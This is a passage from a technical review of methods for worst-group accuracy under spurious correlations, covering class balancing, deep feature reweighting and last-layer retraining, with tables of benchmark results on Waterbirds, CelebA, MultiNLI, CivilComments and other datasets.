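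This rule does not explain the 51.2% that SUBY scored on CivilComments. SUBY keeps about 19,000 non-toxic comments that don't mention an identity, 11,600 non-toxic comments that do, and all 30,515 toxic comments. SUBG keeps 12,731 comments from each group, which gives a similar mix with slightly less data, but it scored 71.8% in the same experiment. The five best settings for SUBY all scored between 49.2% and 51.2%, so the low score can't be due to a single bad run. If Idrissi and colleagues evaluated on the 16 finer groups, SUBY may have made some of the finer non-toxic groups too small, but this is a guess.

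### Accuracy that falls during training

LaBonte and colleagues trained on all four benchmarks and compared the three class-balancing methods on the three benchmarks with unequal classes. Their main models were ConvNeXt-V2 Base for images, with 88 million parameters, and BERT Base for text, with 109 million. They used one standard set of settings for each dataset, without tuning or early stopping, and trained until the models had nearly fitted the training data. This took 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on each of the others. For CelebA, that was about three times the usual number of training steps. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

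On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training under RWY and class upweighting, but not under SUBY. LaBonte and colleagues state in a conference poster that, by the end of training, RWY and class upweighting did no better than ERM on this measure. They report the decline only as curves, but *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives numbers for shorter training runs. The next table shows that paper's results without early stopping, alongside the scores it lists from earlier work for RWY with early stopping.

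| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no early stopping | 72.4 ± 1.0 | 44.1 ± 0.9 | 67.4 ± 2.4 | 63.8 ± 6.2 |
| RWY, no early stopping | 72.6 ± 3.2 | 66.3 ± 3.2 | 67.4 ± 2.4 | 60.2 ± 2.7 |
| RWY, early stopping | 74.5 ± 0.0 | 76.8 ± 7.7 | 68.0 ± 0.4 | 78.9 ± 1.0 |

After these shorter runs, RWY still led ERM by 22 points on CelebA but no longer led on CivilComments, where the early-stopped score is nearly 19 points higher. Other training details differ between the two rows, so early stopping may not explain the whole gap.

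LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting to the minority group within the smaller class. In 20 epochs on CelebA, RWY draws each photograph of a blond person about 67 times and each other photograph about 12 times. The network can memorize the 1,387 blond men instead of learning what they have in common with blond women. This explanation fits CelebA better than CivilComments, where the smaller class has no rare group. As described above, the effect of weighting fades in networks that fit all their training data, which would explain both cases and why SUBY did not collapse.

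The evidence for a decline is good, but the size of the decline depends on the settings. Idrissi and colleagues had already reported that RWY peaks early and then declines on the benchmarks, which gives the finding some independent support, although LaBonte and colleagues write that earlier work had seen the collapse only in a synthetic example. The decline Idrissi and colleagues found was milder. Among their models with weak regularization and no early stopping, RWY still averaged 69.7%, compared with 64.1% for ERM. But they had chosen the learning rate and batch size using group labels, and they trained their text models for only seven epochs.

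A later paper by Hill and colleagues found the same pattern when balancing groups instead of classes. With ResNet-50 and BERT Base, worst-group accuracy fell sharply on CelebA and CivilComments under both RWG and group upweighting. Group upweighting also led to a collapse on MultiNLI and a mild decline on Waterbirds. SUBG, which makes all groups the same size, did well on Waterbirds, and this supports the explanation of why SUBY does not. The two teams share most of their members, so the paper is a useful extension but not an independent replication.

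The decline also matters for Just Train Twice, which assumes that a briefly trained network does badly on the worst group and that further training helps. LaBonte and colleagues point out that the reverse happens under RWY on CelebA and CivilComments, so whether the assumption holds depends on the class balancing used to train the first network.

### Combining the two methods

SUBY wastes data from the larger class, while RWY repeats the smaller class too often. LaBonte and colleagues propose a mixture of the two.

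1. Choose a class ratio between 1:1 and the ratio in the full data.
2. Discard examples from the larger class at random until the classes have that ratio.
3. Train on the remaining data with RWY, so that the batches are balanced on average.

A ratio of 1:1 gives SUBY, and the original ratio gives RWY. On Waterbirds, a ratio of 2:1 keeps 2,226 of the 3,682 landbirds, including about 111 of the 184 on water, twice as many as SUBY keeps. RWY then draws each waterbird twice as often as each landbird, instead of 3.3 times as often without subsampling.

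The mixture beat the other class-balancing methods on Waterbirds, with 81.1% at a 2:1 ratio, and on CivilComments, with 77.6% at a 3:1 ratio. Its lead on Waterbirds was small, since RWY scored 79.9%. On CelebA the mixture reduced the collapse but did not beat SUBY, which reached 74.1%. Discarding data is necessary. When LaBonte and colleagues kept all the data and sampled the classes at 2:1 instead, the results were worse because the batches were still unbalanced.

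Choosing the ratio may not require group labels in the validation set. Selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same choice as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. Selecting by another score that needs no group labels led to the same choice on two of them, but on Waterbirds it led to RWY, which was 1.2 points worse.

### Larger models

In the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues described above, larger models had lower worst-group accuracy even with group weights. LaBonte and colleagues tested the effect of size in pretrained networks, using six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 (3.4 to 88 million parameters) and five of BERT (4.4 to 109 million). With a suitable class-balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 points among models that fitted every training example and up to 40 points among models that did not. Without class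 balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse, with the most severe harm on CivilComments.

The evidence for combining scale with class balancing varies by dataset. MultiNLI needs no class balancing, so its improvement with model size comes from scale alone. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell slightly once the models were large enough to fit all the data, even with a suitable method. LaBonte and colleagues also repeated an earlier ResNet scaling study that had not balanced the classes. Adding class balancing made the trend with size much more favourable on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised accuracy at every size but did not change the trend.

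### Unequal spread within a class

Since class balancing leaves gaps between groups, LaBonte and colleagues looked for a trace of these gaps in the networks' features, the inputs to the last layer. They measured how widely the features of each group spread around their mean. If $z_i$ is the feature vector of example $i$ and $\bar z_g$ is the mean in group $g$, the covariance matrix of the group is

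$$\Sigma_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} (z_i - \bar z_g)(z_i - \bar z_g)^\top$$

Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1(\Sigma_g)$, is the variance in the direction where the group spreads most. For each class $y$ they compared the minority group with the majority group:

$$\rho_y = \frac{\lambda_1(\Sigma_{\text{minority}})}{\lambda_1(\Sigma_{\text{majority}})}$$

The ratio was at least 1 for every class on all four benchmarks, except for one seed for the non-blond class on CelebA. The minority group in a class therefore spreads more widely than the majority group, which could make it harder for a linear last layer to classify. The group with the largest eigenvalue was always a minority group but not always the one with the lowest accuracy.

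LaBonte and colleagues also checked whether the class with the largest $\rho_y$ was the class with the largest accuracy gap between its groups. It was in all three runs on both CelebA and CivilComments, two of three on Waterbirds and one of three on MultiNLI. That makes nine matches out of twelve, where random guessing would give five or six, and runs on the same dataset are not independent. Part of the unequal spread may also be a statistical artefact, because the largest eigenvalue of an estimated covariance matrix tends to be too high when the sample is small, and Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land. That bias should be negligible for the large groups in CivilComments, so it can't explain all of the unequal spread. They did not test whether making the spreads more equal would raise worst-group accuracy, so the wider spread could as easily be a result of poor learning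 on the minority groups as a cause of it.

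## Retraining the last layer on group-balanced data

SUBG, RWG, group DRO and class balancing all change how the whole network trains. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), proposed by Kirichenko and colleagues, trains the network normally, then replaces only the last layer with one fitted to held-out data that has the same number of examples from every group. On all four benchmarks, DFR's worst-group accuracy is either higher than group DRO's or within three points of it. However, DFR fits parameters to validation examples that group DRO uses only to choose settings.

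### The DFR procedure

The feature extractor, every layer before the last, turns an input into a vector of features $z$ (2,048 numbers in ResNet-50). The last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of these features. DFR has five steps.

1. Train the network with ERM on the full training set, without group labels or early stopping.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and compute $z$ for every held-out example. On the benchmarks, the held-out data are the usual validation set with its group labels.
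3. Keep all the held-out examples in the smallest group and pick the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fit a new last layer to this subset by logistic regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, the fit in step 4 solves

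$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{i} \log\left(1 + \exp(-y_i(w\cdot z_i + b))\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

DFR tunes only the penalty strength $\lambda$. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer to half of the validation set, chose among seven values of $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted it on the whole set.

An $\ell_1$ penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which matters on Waterbirds, where each fit has about 500 images for 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging the layers from several fits also helps. On CelebA, where each fit uses only 182 photographs per group, a single fit reached 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%. The average of several linear layers is itself a linear layer, so the final network is no larger than the original.

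DFR depends much less than ERM on the settings of the original training run. Across eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. After DFR, the same networks scored between 88.0% and 93.1%.

### Earlier work on retraining the classifier

Retraining only the last layer on balanced data had already worked for rare classes. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied datasets in which a few classes have many images and most have few. One of these, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 images each. Their method, classifier re-training (cRT), trains a network on the original imbalanced data, freezes the feature extractor, and trains a new last layer for ten epochs on batches sampled equally from all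 classes.

With a ResNeXt-50 network, cRT raised accuracy on a class-balanced test set from 44.4% to 49.5%. Training the whole network with class-balanced sampling reached only 45.1%. For classes with fewer than 20 training images, cRT raised accuracy from 7.7% to 27.0%, while classes with more than 100 images lost about four points. Retraining more of the network worked worse. Accuracy was 48.9% when the last block of layers was retrained with the classifier, and 46.3% when the whole network was retrained.

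Kang and colleagues also found that the last layer's weight vectors were longer for classes with more images. Dividing each vector $w_j$ by $\|w_j\|^\tau$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1, reached 49.4% accuracy without retraining. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), which builds on cRT, reports that balanced retraining improves accuracy on rare classes even when the first stage already corrects for class frequencies.

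Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, extended the idea from classes to subgroups. They argued that, in certain settings, the bias of large networks against rare subgroups is confined to the classification layer. They proposed correcting it after training, either by retraining that layer on the learned features or by moving the decision threshold. They retrained on a subset of the training data, while DFR uses held-out data.

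### Results on the four benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained networks as in the earlier comparisons. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, then mean accuracy weighted by each group's share of the training data, both in per cent. Spread Spurious Attribute uses a group-labelled validation set to infer group labels for the training set.

| Benchmark | ERM | DFR | Group DRO | Spread Spurious Attribute |
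|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 89.0 / 92.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 89.8 / 92.8 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 76.6 / 79.9 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 69.9 / 88.2 |

Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy is 81.5% for DFR and 82.0% for group DRO. The largest differences are group DRO's 3.0-point lead on MultiNLI and DFR's 1.5-point lead on Waterbirds. The 0.6-point gap on CelebA amounts to about one test photograph, and the gap on CivilComments is smaller than the variation between DFR's runs. DFR's mean accuracy is four to five points lower than ERM's, except on MultiNLI, where it is 0.7 points lower. The size of the drop on CelebA is uncertain, because a second table in the same paper lists DFR's mean accuracy there as 89.6% instead of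 91.3%.

Part of DFR's gain over ERM again exists because the ERM baseline was not tuned. DFR leads that baseline by 41 points on CelebA, but it leads the tuned ERM scores of Idrissi and colleagues by 7 to 9 points on every dataset.

Several other baselines come from earlier papers. Group DRO's scores on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI match those from the final search by Sagawa and colleagues. Its CivilComments score matches the one from Idrissi and colleagues, though Kirichenko and colleagues don't specify its source. Reusing the group DRO scores does not favour DFR on the image datasets, because they are higher than those Idrissi and colleagues later obtained for group DRO.

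The comparison with SUBG is more doubtful. Kirichenko and colleagues list the SUBG scores of Idrissi and colleagues for three datasets but none for CivilComments, where they describe DFR as the best method. Idrissi and colleagues had reported 71.8% for SUBG and 72.0% for RWG on that dataset, both higher than DFR's 70.1%. DFR's score is for the 16 overlapping groups of the WILDS version. If Idrissi and colleagues used the same groups, DFR was not the best method.

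### Held-out data and training data

DFR can also fit the new layer to a balanced subset of the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with the usual feature extractor and with one trained without the minority groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy with standard deviations over five runs.

| Data for the last layer | Data for the feature extractor | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
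|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | All training data | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 74.7 ± 0.7 | 70.1 ± 0.8 |
| Training | All training data | 90.2 ± 0.8 | 80.7 ± 2.4 | 71.5 ± 0.6 | 58.0 ± 1.3 |
| Training | Training data without minority groups | 89.9 ± 0.6 | 89.0 ± 1.1 | 73.0 ± 0.6 | 66.5 ± 0.7 |

With the usual feature extractor, reusing training data lowered accuracy by between 2.7 points on Waterbirds and 12.1 on CivilComments. On CelebA, it lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. A shortage of data can't explain that loss, because a balanced subset of CelebA's training data has 1,387 photographs per group, nearly eight times as many as a subset of the validation data.

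Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the loss to a shift in the features. A feature extractor that has trained on a minority example may have memorized it, and so produce different features for it than for new examples of the same group. The new last layer is then trained on features that are distributed differently from those at test time. In a two-dimensional projection of the Waterbirds features, the minority groups' training images were visibly displaced from their test images, while validation and test images overlapped.

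The last row of the table supports this explanation. The same training data gave much better results on CelebA and CivilComments when the feature extractor had never seen the minority examples. The validation set's advantage on CelebA therefore does not come from any special resemblance to the test set. Removing the minority groups did not help on Waterbirds, although Kirichenko and colleagues write that it improved the result on every dataset.

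### Subsampling and sampling the held-out data

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the worst-group accuracy of DFR with that of cRT and two intermediate methods, which sample every group equally often instead of discarding data.

| Method for the last layer | Data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced sampling (cRT) | Training | 74.5 | 52.9 |
| Group-balanced sampling | Training | 76.5 | 56.1 |
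| Group-balanced sampling | Validation | 89.2 | 67.7 |
| DFR without the $\ell_1$ penalty | Validation | 87.7 | 86.0 |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 |

They conclude that discarding data works better than balanced sampling. But the comparison doesn't isolate that difference, because the sampling methods also used stochastic gradient descent for ten epochs, without the penalty or the averaging. On Waterbirds, sampling did slightly better than DFR without its penalty, so discarding data has no clear advantage there. On CelebA, sampling still trailed DFR without its penalty by 18 points. Averaging probably explains little of that gap, since a single fit with the penalty reached 85%, but the difference in optimizer could matter.

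As in the long-tail experiments, retraining more layers did not help. Retraining the last two layers on the balanced validation data gave the same accuracy on Waterbirds as retraining only the last layer, 93.1%, and was a point lower on CelebA. Retraining the last block reduced accuracy to 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA, and retraining every layer from scratch reduced it to 35.6% and 77.8%.

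### How much the validation data help

Group DRO and DFR both need a validation set with group labels to choose hyperparameters, but DFR also fits the last layer to that set. On Waterbirds, the training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land and the validation set has 133, so DFR learns from 189 in total. Each balanced subset holds 133 images from each of the four groups, or 532 in all. Half of these come from the two minority groups, so every fit adds 266 minority images to the 240 in the training set.

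This advantage is much smaller on the other datasets. The validation set adds 182 blond men to the 1,387 in CelebA's training set (13%) and 613 examples to the 1,521 in MultiNLI's smallest training group (40%), compared with a 238% increase for waterbirds on land. Waterbirds is also the only dataset on which DFR beats group DRO by more than a fraction of a point. The advantage comes from the artificial mix of groups in the Waterbirds validation set, so a random split of real data would not provide it.

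The version of DFR that withholds the minority groups from the feature extractor allows a fairer comparison. Like group DRO, it trains only on the training set and uses the validation set only for selection. It trails group DRO by 1.5 points on Waterbirds, 4.7 on MultiNLI and 3.4 on CivilComments, and ties with it on CelebA. With the same data, group DRO is ahead by an average of 2.4 points. Adding the validation set to group DRO's training data would be another fair test, but Kirichenko and colleagues do not report it.

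Features learned from the full training set contribute to DFR's results, along with the validation images. When Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a whole ImageNet-pretrained network on only the balanced validation set, it reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. DFR was about four points better on both.

Kirichenko and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that nearly all methods in this field already use group labels to tune their settings. They argue that anyone who has such labels should also use them to find a better model. This is sound practical advice, and DFR needs far fewer labels than group DRO. On CelebA, DFR needs them for the 19,867 validation photographs, while group DRO needs them for all 182,637 photographs in the training and validation sets. However, this does not show which method learns more from the same data.

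Spread Spurious Attribute is a better comparison for DFR because it uses the same group labels and also trains on the validation set. DFR leads it by 3.9 points on Waterbirds and 0.2 on CivilComments, and trails by 1.5 on CelebA and 1.9 on MultiNLI. On average, DFR reaches 81.5% and Spread Spurious Attribute 81.3%. With the same labels, refitting one layer does about as well as a more elaborate method that infers labels for the whole training set.

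### Choosing weights instead of discarding data

DFR discards most of its held-out data to equalize the groups. Weighting the loss instead would keep all the data, but weights lose their effect when a model can fit every example. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) works out how much weight a rare class needs when the last layer has fewer features than retraining examples, but not far fewer.

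Their theory covers two classes whose features follow Gaussian distributions with the same round shape and opposite centres. The minority class has $n_+$ examples, the majority class has $n_-$, and the last layer has $d$ features. Write $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ for the classes' shares of the $n$ examples and $\delta$ for $d/n$. For squared loss, as $d$ and $n$ grow in a fixed ratio, both classes have the same test error if the weight on each minority example is

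$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta} = \frac{n_- - d/2}{n_+ - d/2}$$

The usual weight is the ratio of the class sizes, $n_-/n_+$. The second form of the formula subtracts half the number of features from each class size. A linear model fits its training examples more closely than new ones, and this effect is stronger for the smaller class. The minority's training errors therefore shrink more and affect the boundary less than expected from the class size, and the extra weight compensates. If $n_+$ is below $d/2$, no weight makes the errors equal.

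For example, with 200 minority examples, 800 majority examples, 200 features and class centres four standard deviations apart, the usual weight is 4 and the corrected weight is $(800-100)/(200-100) = 7$. Solving the equations of Stromberg and colleagues for this case gives the following test errors.

| Method | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.36% | 1.67% |
| Weight 4 | 5.65% | 4.09% |
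| Weight 7 | 5.51% | 5.51% |
| Subsampling to 200 per class | 9.12% | 9.12% |

Weighting clearly beats subsampling here because subsampling leaves only 400 examples for 200 features. Correcting the weight matters much less. By Stromberg and colleagues' equations, the corrected weight lowers the worst-group error by only 0.14 points and raises the majority's error by 1.42 points, although they write that it strongly outperforms the usual weight in a simulation with these proportions.

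Their proof that the corrected weight minimizes the worst-class error assumes that raising the weight always lowers the minority's error. This assumption can fail because a heavy weight on few examples also makes the fit noisier. With 300 features instead of 200, the corrected weight of 13 gives a worst-class error of 8.4%, compared with 7.9% for the usual weight of 4. Stromberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when the classes are far apart. Even an unweighted model can do better in that case, though all the errors are very small.

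They tested the formula on real images by retraining the last layer of a ResNet-34 with squared loss. One task was to recognize straight hair in CelebA, where 21% of the photographs show it. Another was to tell planes from trucks in CIFAR-10, with planes cut to 9% of the data. They varied the number of retraining images and repeated each fit ten times. With 20 images, the best weight was larger than the ratio of class sizes, and the corrected weight gave a clearly lower worst-class error than that ratio did. With 1,000 CelebA photographs, the two weights were nearly equal, and neither was optimal.

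For $d$, these tests used the number of directions that explain 99% of the features' variance instead of the network's real number of features. Stromberg and colleagues counted 3 such directions for CelebA and 2 for planes and trucks. In another test, on deer and horses, they counted 9. The formula then had no solution for 20 images, and the two classes' errors were indeed not equal at any weight up to 60. They acknowledge that the count is a heuristic, and they tested weights for classes but not for groups.

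Whether weighting could replace subsampling in DFR depends on the choice of $d$. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, and ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. If the formula carried over to groups and $d$ included every feature, no weight would be large enough. If $d$ included only a few directions, the usual weights would be nearly right, and weighting should do at least as well as subsampling. Group-balanced sampling reached 67.7% on CelebA, which fits the larger $d$ better, but a poorly tuned optimizer could have produced the same result.

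## What ordinary training and group DRO each learn in their features

DFR performs nearly as well as group DRO using features that ERM learned. Perhaps group DRO learns better features than ERM, and DFR makes up the difference with its balanced held-out data. Or perhaps group DRO's features are no better than ERM's, and its large lead over ERM comes from the last layer.

To tell these apart, let $A(f, h)$ be the worst-group accuracy of a network with feature extractor $f$ and last layer $h$. Group DRO's lead over ERM is

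$$A(f_{\text{DRO}}, h_{\text{DRO}}) - A(f_{\text{ERM}}, h_{\text{ERM}})$$

which mixes the effects of both parts. The test is to refit both last layers with DFR on the same held-out data. With $h^*$ for the new layers, the difference becomes

$$A(f_{\text{DRO}}, h^*_{\text{DRO}}) - A(f_{\text{ERM}}, h^*_{\text{ERM}})$$

Apart from random variation, this must come from the features. Each accuracy measures how well a linear layer can decode the core feature from them.

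### Removing the background

Kirichenko and colleagues first checked whether ERM networks that rely on the background can recognize the bird at all. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on four versions of Waterbirds, then tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
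|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks that scored 73.8% and 38.4% both reached about 94% once the background was removed, within two points of the network trained only on grey. They had learned to recognize the bird, but a misleading background could outweigh it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a class on a full image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In the minority groups, the background's score favors the wrong class, so a last layer that gave the background less weight would correct many of the errors.

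The results were similar in the reverse task, where the networks classified the background and the bird was the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with a 95% correlation and 36.1% with a perfect one. Removing the bird raised both scores to about 93%. So the networks have no fixed bias toward backgrounds over objects.

The experiment can't separate what the networks learned about birds in fine-tuning from what they learned in pretraining. ImageNet includes many images of birds, so a network pretrained on it may recognize them whatever happens in fine-tuning.

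### Decoding the core feature in Dominoes

To avoid this problem, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-20, from random weights on Dominoes, a set of artificial images that each have two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious attribute. The bottom half determines the label and shows a 7 or a 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the hardest. The top half agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

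With a perfect correlation, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the networks' features on held-out images with balanced groups. The regression recovered the core feature with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the vehicles. With a correlation of 95% or 99%, it did nearly as well on all three versions as a network trained and tested without the spurious half.

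Features learned for one task often help with another, so high decoding accuracy doesn't prove that a network learned the core feature. To measure this effect, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks only on the 0 or 1 and then decoded the bottom half. Decoding accuracy was 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles. The networks trained with a perfect correlation clearly beat this baseline only on the digits, where they reached 99%. On the clothes they did about as well as the baseline, so their high score is no evidence that they had learned anything about coats and dresses. When the correlation was 95% or 99%, decoding beat the baseline on all three versions.

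Stronger correlations also damaged the features in ColorMNIST, where each of five classes of handwritten digits has its own usual colour. ERM reached 94.5% worst-group accuracy when colour and class were unrelated. With a 95% correlation, ERM fell to 40.8%, and DFR raised it to 91.6%. With a perfect correlation, ERM fell to 0%, and DFR raised it only to 77.3%. A spurious correlation can therefore make ERM learn worse features, even if ERM still learns much more than its predictions suggest. The four standard benchmarks all have imperfect correlations, which favours DFR.

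### The same last layer on different features

Izmailov and colleagues applied the test to ERM, RWY, RWG and group DRO on the four standard benchmarks and two further datasets, one of which is FMOW, a collection of satellite images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent before and after refitting the last layer with DFR. They list early-stopped RWG only for the datasets where early stopping helped.

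| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | FMOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 → 91.1 | 44.0 → 89.4 | 67.5 → 72.6 | 61.0 → 78.8 | 31.4 → 41.6 |
| RWY | 65.4 → 90.4 | 46.1 → 88.3 | 68.0 → 72.2 | 63.4 → 78.5 | 30.5 → 40.9 |
| RWG | 67.7 → 91.3 | 49.1 → 85.4 | 62.0 → 71.6 | 73.5 → 79.3 | 31.2 → 41.1 |
| RWG, early stopping | 77.4 → 90.7 | 83.7 → 89.8 | – | 74.7 → 77.0 | – |
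| Group DRO | 68.5 → 88.2 | 66.3 → 90.4 | 70.1 → 71.8 | 70.6 → 80.2 | 30.2 → 40.3 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.6 → 90.0 | 90.6 → 91.1 | 73.5 → 73.3 | 80.4 → 77.3 | 33.1 → 42.5 |

Early-stopped group DRO leads ERM by an average of 19 points before refitting but only 0.1 points afterwards, when ERM is ahead on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The largest advantage of any robust method over ERM after refitting is 1.7 points, or about three test photographs, for group DRO on CelebA. Changing the settings of ordinary training can also produce differences of this size. With the same kind of network and the same DFR procedure, Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 92.9% from ERM features on Waterbirds and 74.7% on MultiNLI, both about two points higher than in this table.

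Refitting the last layer did not improve the best group DRO runs on the standard benchmarks by more than half a point, but it improved the group DRO networks that had trained to the end by 24 points on CelebA and 20 on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues infer that networks may give spurious features more weight late in training but still keep the information about the core feature. If so, early stopping mainly protects the last layer. RWG on CelebA is an exception, because its features gave 85.4% after full training and 89.8% with early stopping. Memorizing the blond men may have damaged those features.

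Regularization also seems to act mostly on the last layer. On CelebA, ERM without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the strengths tried, about five points below the best, but the highest after the last layer was refitted. On MultiNLI, a weight decay of 1 raised accuracy after refitting only from 73.8% to 74.6%, and a weight decay of 3 lowered it to 66.0%. FMOW was the only image dataset on which weight decay appeared to improve the features. Group DRO needs strong regularization to do well on images, but these ERM results suggest that this is not because regularization improves the features.

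A weakness of this test is that DFR is not guaranteed to find the best last layer for a model's features, as Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge. On CivilComments, refitting lowered group DRO's accuracy from 80.4% to 77.3%, so the original last layer was better. When each method uses the better of its original and refitted last layers, early-stopped group DRO leads ERM by 0.9 to 1.7 points on four datasets and trails by 0.5 on Waterbirds. Group DRO's features may therefore have a small advantage, but its original last layer was also trained on the whole group-labelled training set, which could explain the lead by itself.

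### Satellite images and chest X-rays

The two additional datasets contain images unlike those in ImageNet, so a network has to learn more of its features from them. In FMOW, the network classifies satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The groups are five world regions, regardless of class, and range from 1,582 training images for Africa to 34,816 for Europe. The classifier should do well in every region, but it doesn't need to ignore the region.

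Refitting the last layer on validation images added about 10 points to both ERM and group DRO on FMOW. Most of this gain probably comes from adapting the layer to a later period rather than to regions, since the training images date from before 2016 and the validation and test images are more recent. Izmailov and colleagues explain group DRO's improvement this way. The two methods' features still appear about equally good, but group DRO led by only 1.7 points before refitting.

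The task in the X-ray dataset, CXR-14, is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Many of the positive images show a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, and networks use the drain as a shortcut. The training images have no labels for drains, so Izmailov and colleagues could compare only ERM and RWY, not group DRO. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. They computed it separately for sick patients with and without a drain and reported the lower value. Refitting raised this value from 68.8% to 71.6% for ERM and from 71.3% to 72.5% for RWY.

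Izmailov and colleagues also couldn't balance the groups, because no healthy patient in the data has a drain, so they refitted the last layer on all the validation images. The small gains suggest that the original last layers already weighted the features fairly well, but the lack of balanced data could also explain why the gains were small.

### Architecture and pretraining

The choice of network made a larger difference than the choice of training method. Izmailov and colleagues trained 236 models with ERM on the four image datasets, varying the architecture and the pretraining. On every dataset except the X-rays, models with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. This nearly linear relation held for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

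The best results came from ConvNeXt, a modern family of convolutional networks. The Large version, pretrained on ImageNet-22k (a bigger collection with about 22,000 classes) and then on standard ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after refitting. The Small version reached 50.6% on FMOW, compared with the best published result of 47.6%. These scores are 6, 3 and 9 points higher, respectively, than those of refitted ResNet-50. They do not show that ERM beats group DRO on ConvNeXt, because the published group DRO experiments used weaker networks and did not fit parameters on the validation set.

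A better language model had a similar effect on MultiNLI. DeBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT, scored 81.2% with ERM before refitting and 84.8% after. Both scores are above the 78% that group DRO reached with BERT in the best runs reported earlier.

Pretraining also limits what the test can show about training methods. The next table shows worst-group accuracy after refitting for networks with and without pretraining and fine-tuning. The image results, for ResNet-50, come from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the MultiNLI results, for BERT-Base, come from Izmailov and colleagues.

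| Feature extractor | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, not trained on the benchmark | 88.7% | 73.1% | 37.4% |
| Trained on the benchmark from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% | 45.4% |
| Pretrained, then trained on the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% | 73.8% |

On Waterbirds, a network that had never trained on the benchmark's training set came within about four points of one that had. ERM and group DRO start from the same pretrained weights, so their features have little room to differ there. With ConvNeXt Large pretrained only on ImageNet-22k, training on Waterbirds raised the result from 94.0% to just 94.3%. This small gain is unsurprising because many of the bird species are classes in ImageNet-22k. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning.

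The other two datasets provide better evidence. Training on the benchmark added 15 points on CelebA and 36 on MultiNLI, so a method that learned much better features could have scored noticeably higher. But after refitting, group DRO beat ERM by only 1.7 points on CelebA and 0.7 on MultiNLI.

### What equal decoding leaves open

Two feature extractors can give the same accuracy after refitting even if their features differ greatly in relative size. Suppose each outputs two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the spurious attribute. In one extractor, the core number has a typical size of 0.1 and the spurious number 1, and in the other the sizes are reversed. Without noise, a last layer fitted to balanced data reaches the same accuracy on both, because it can multiply the core number by as much as it needs. DFR also rescales the features, which removes the difference in size.

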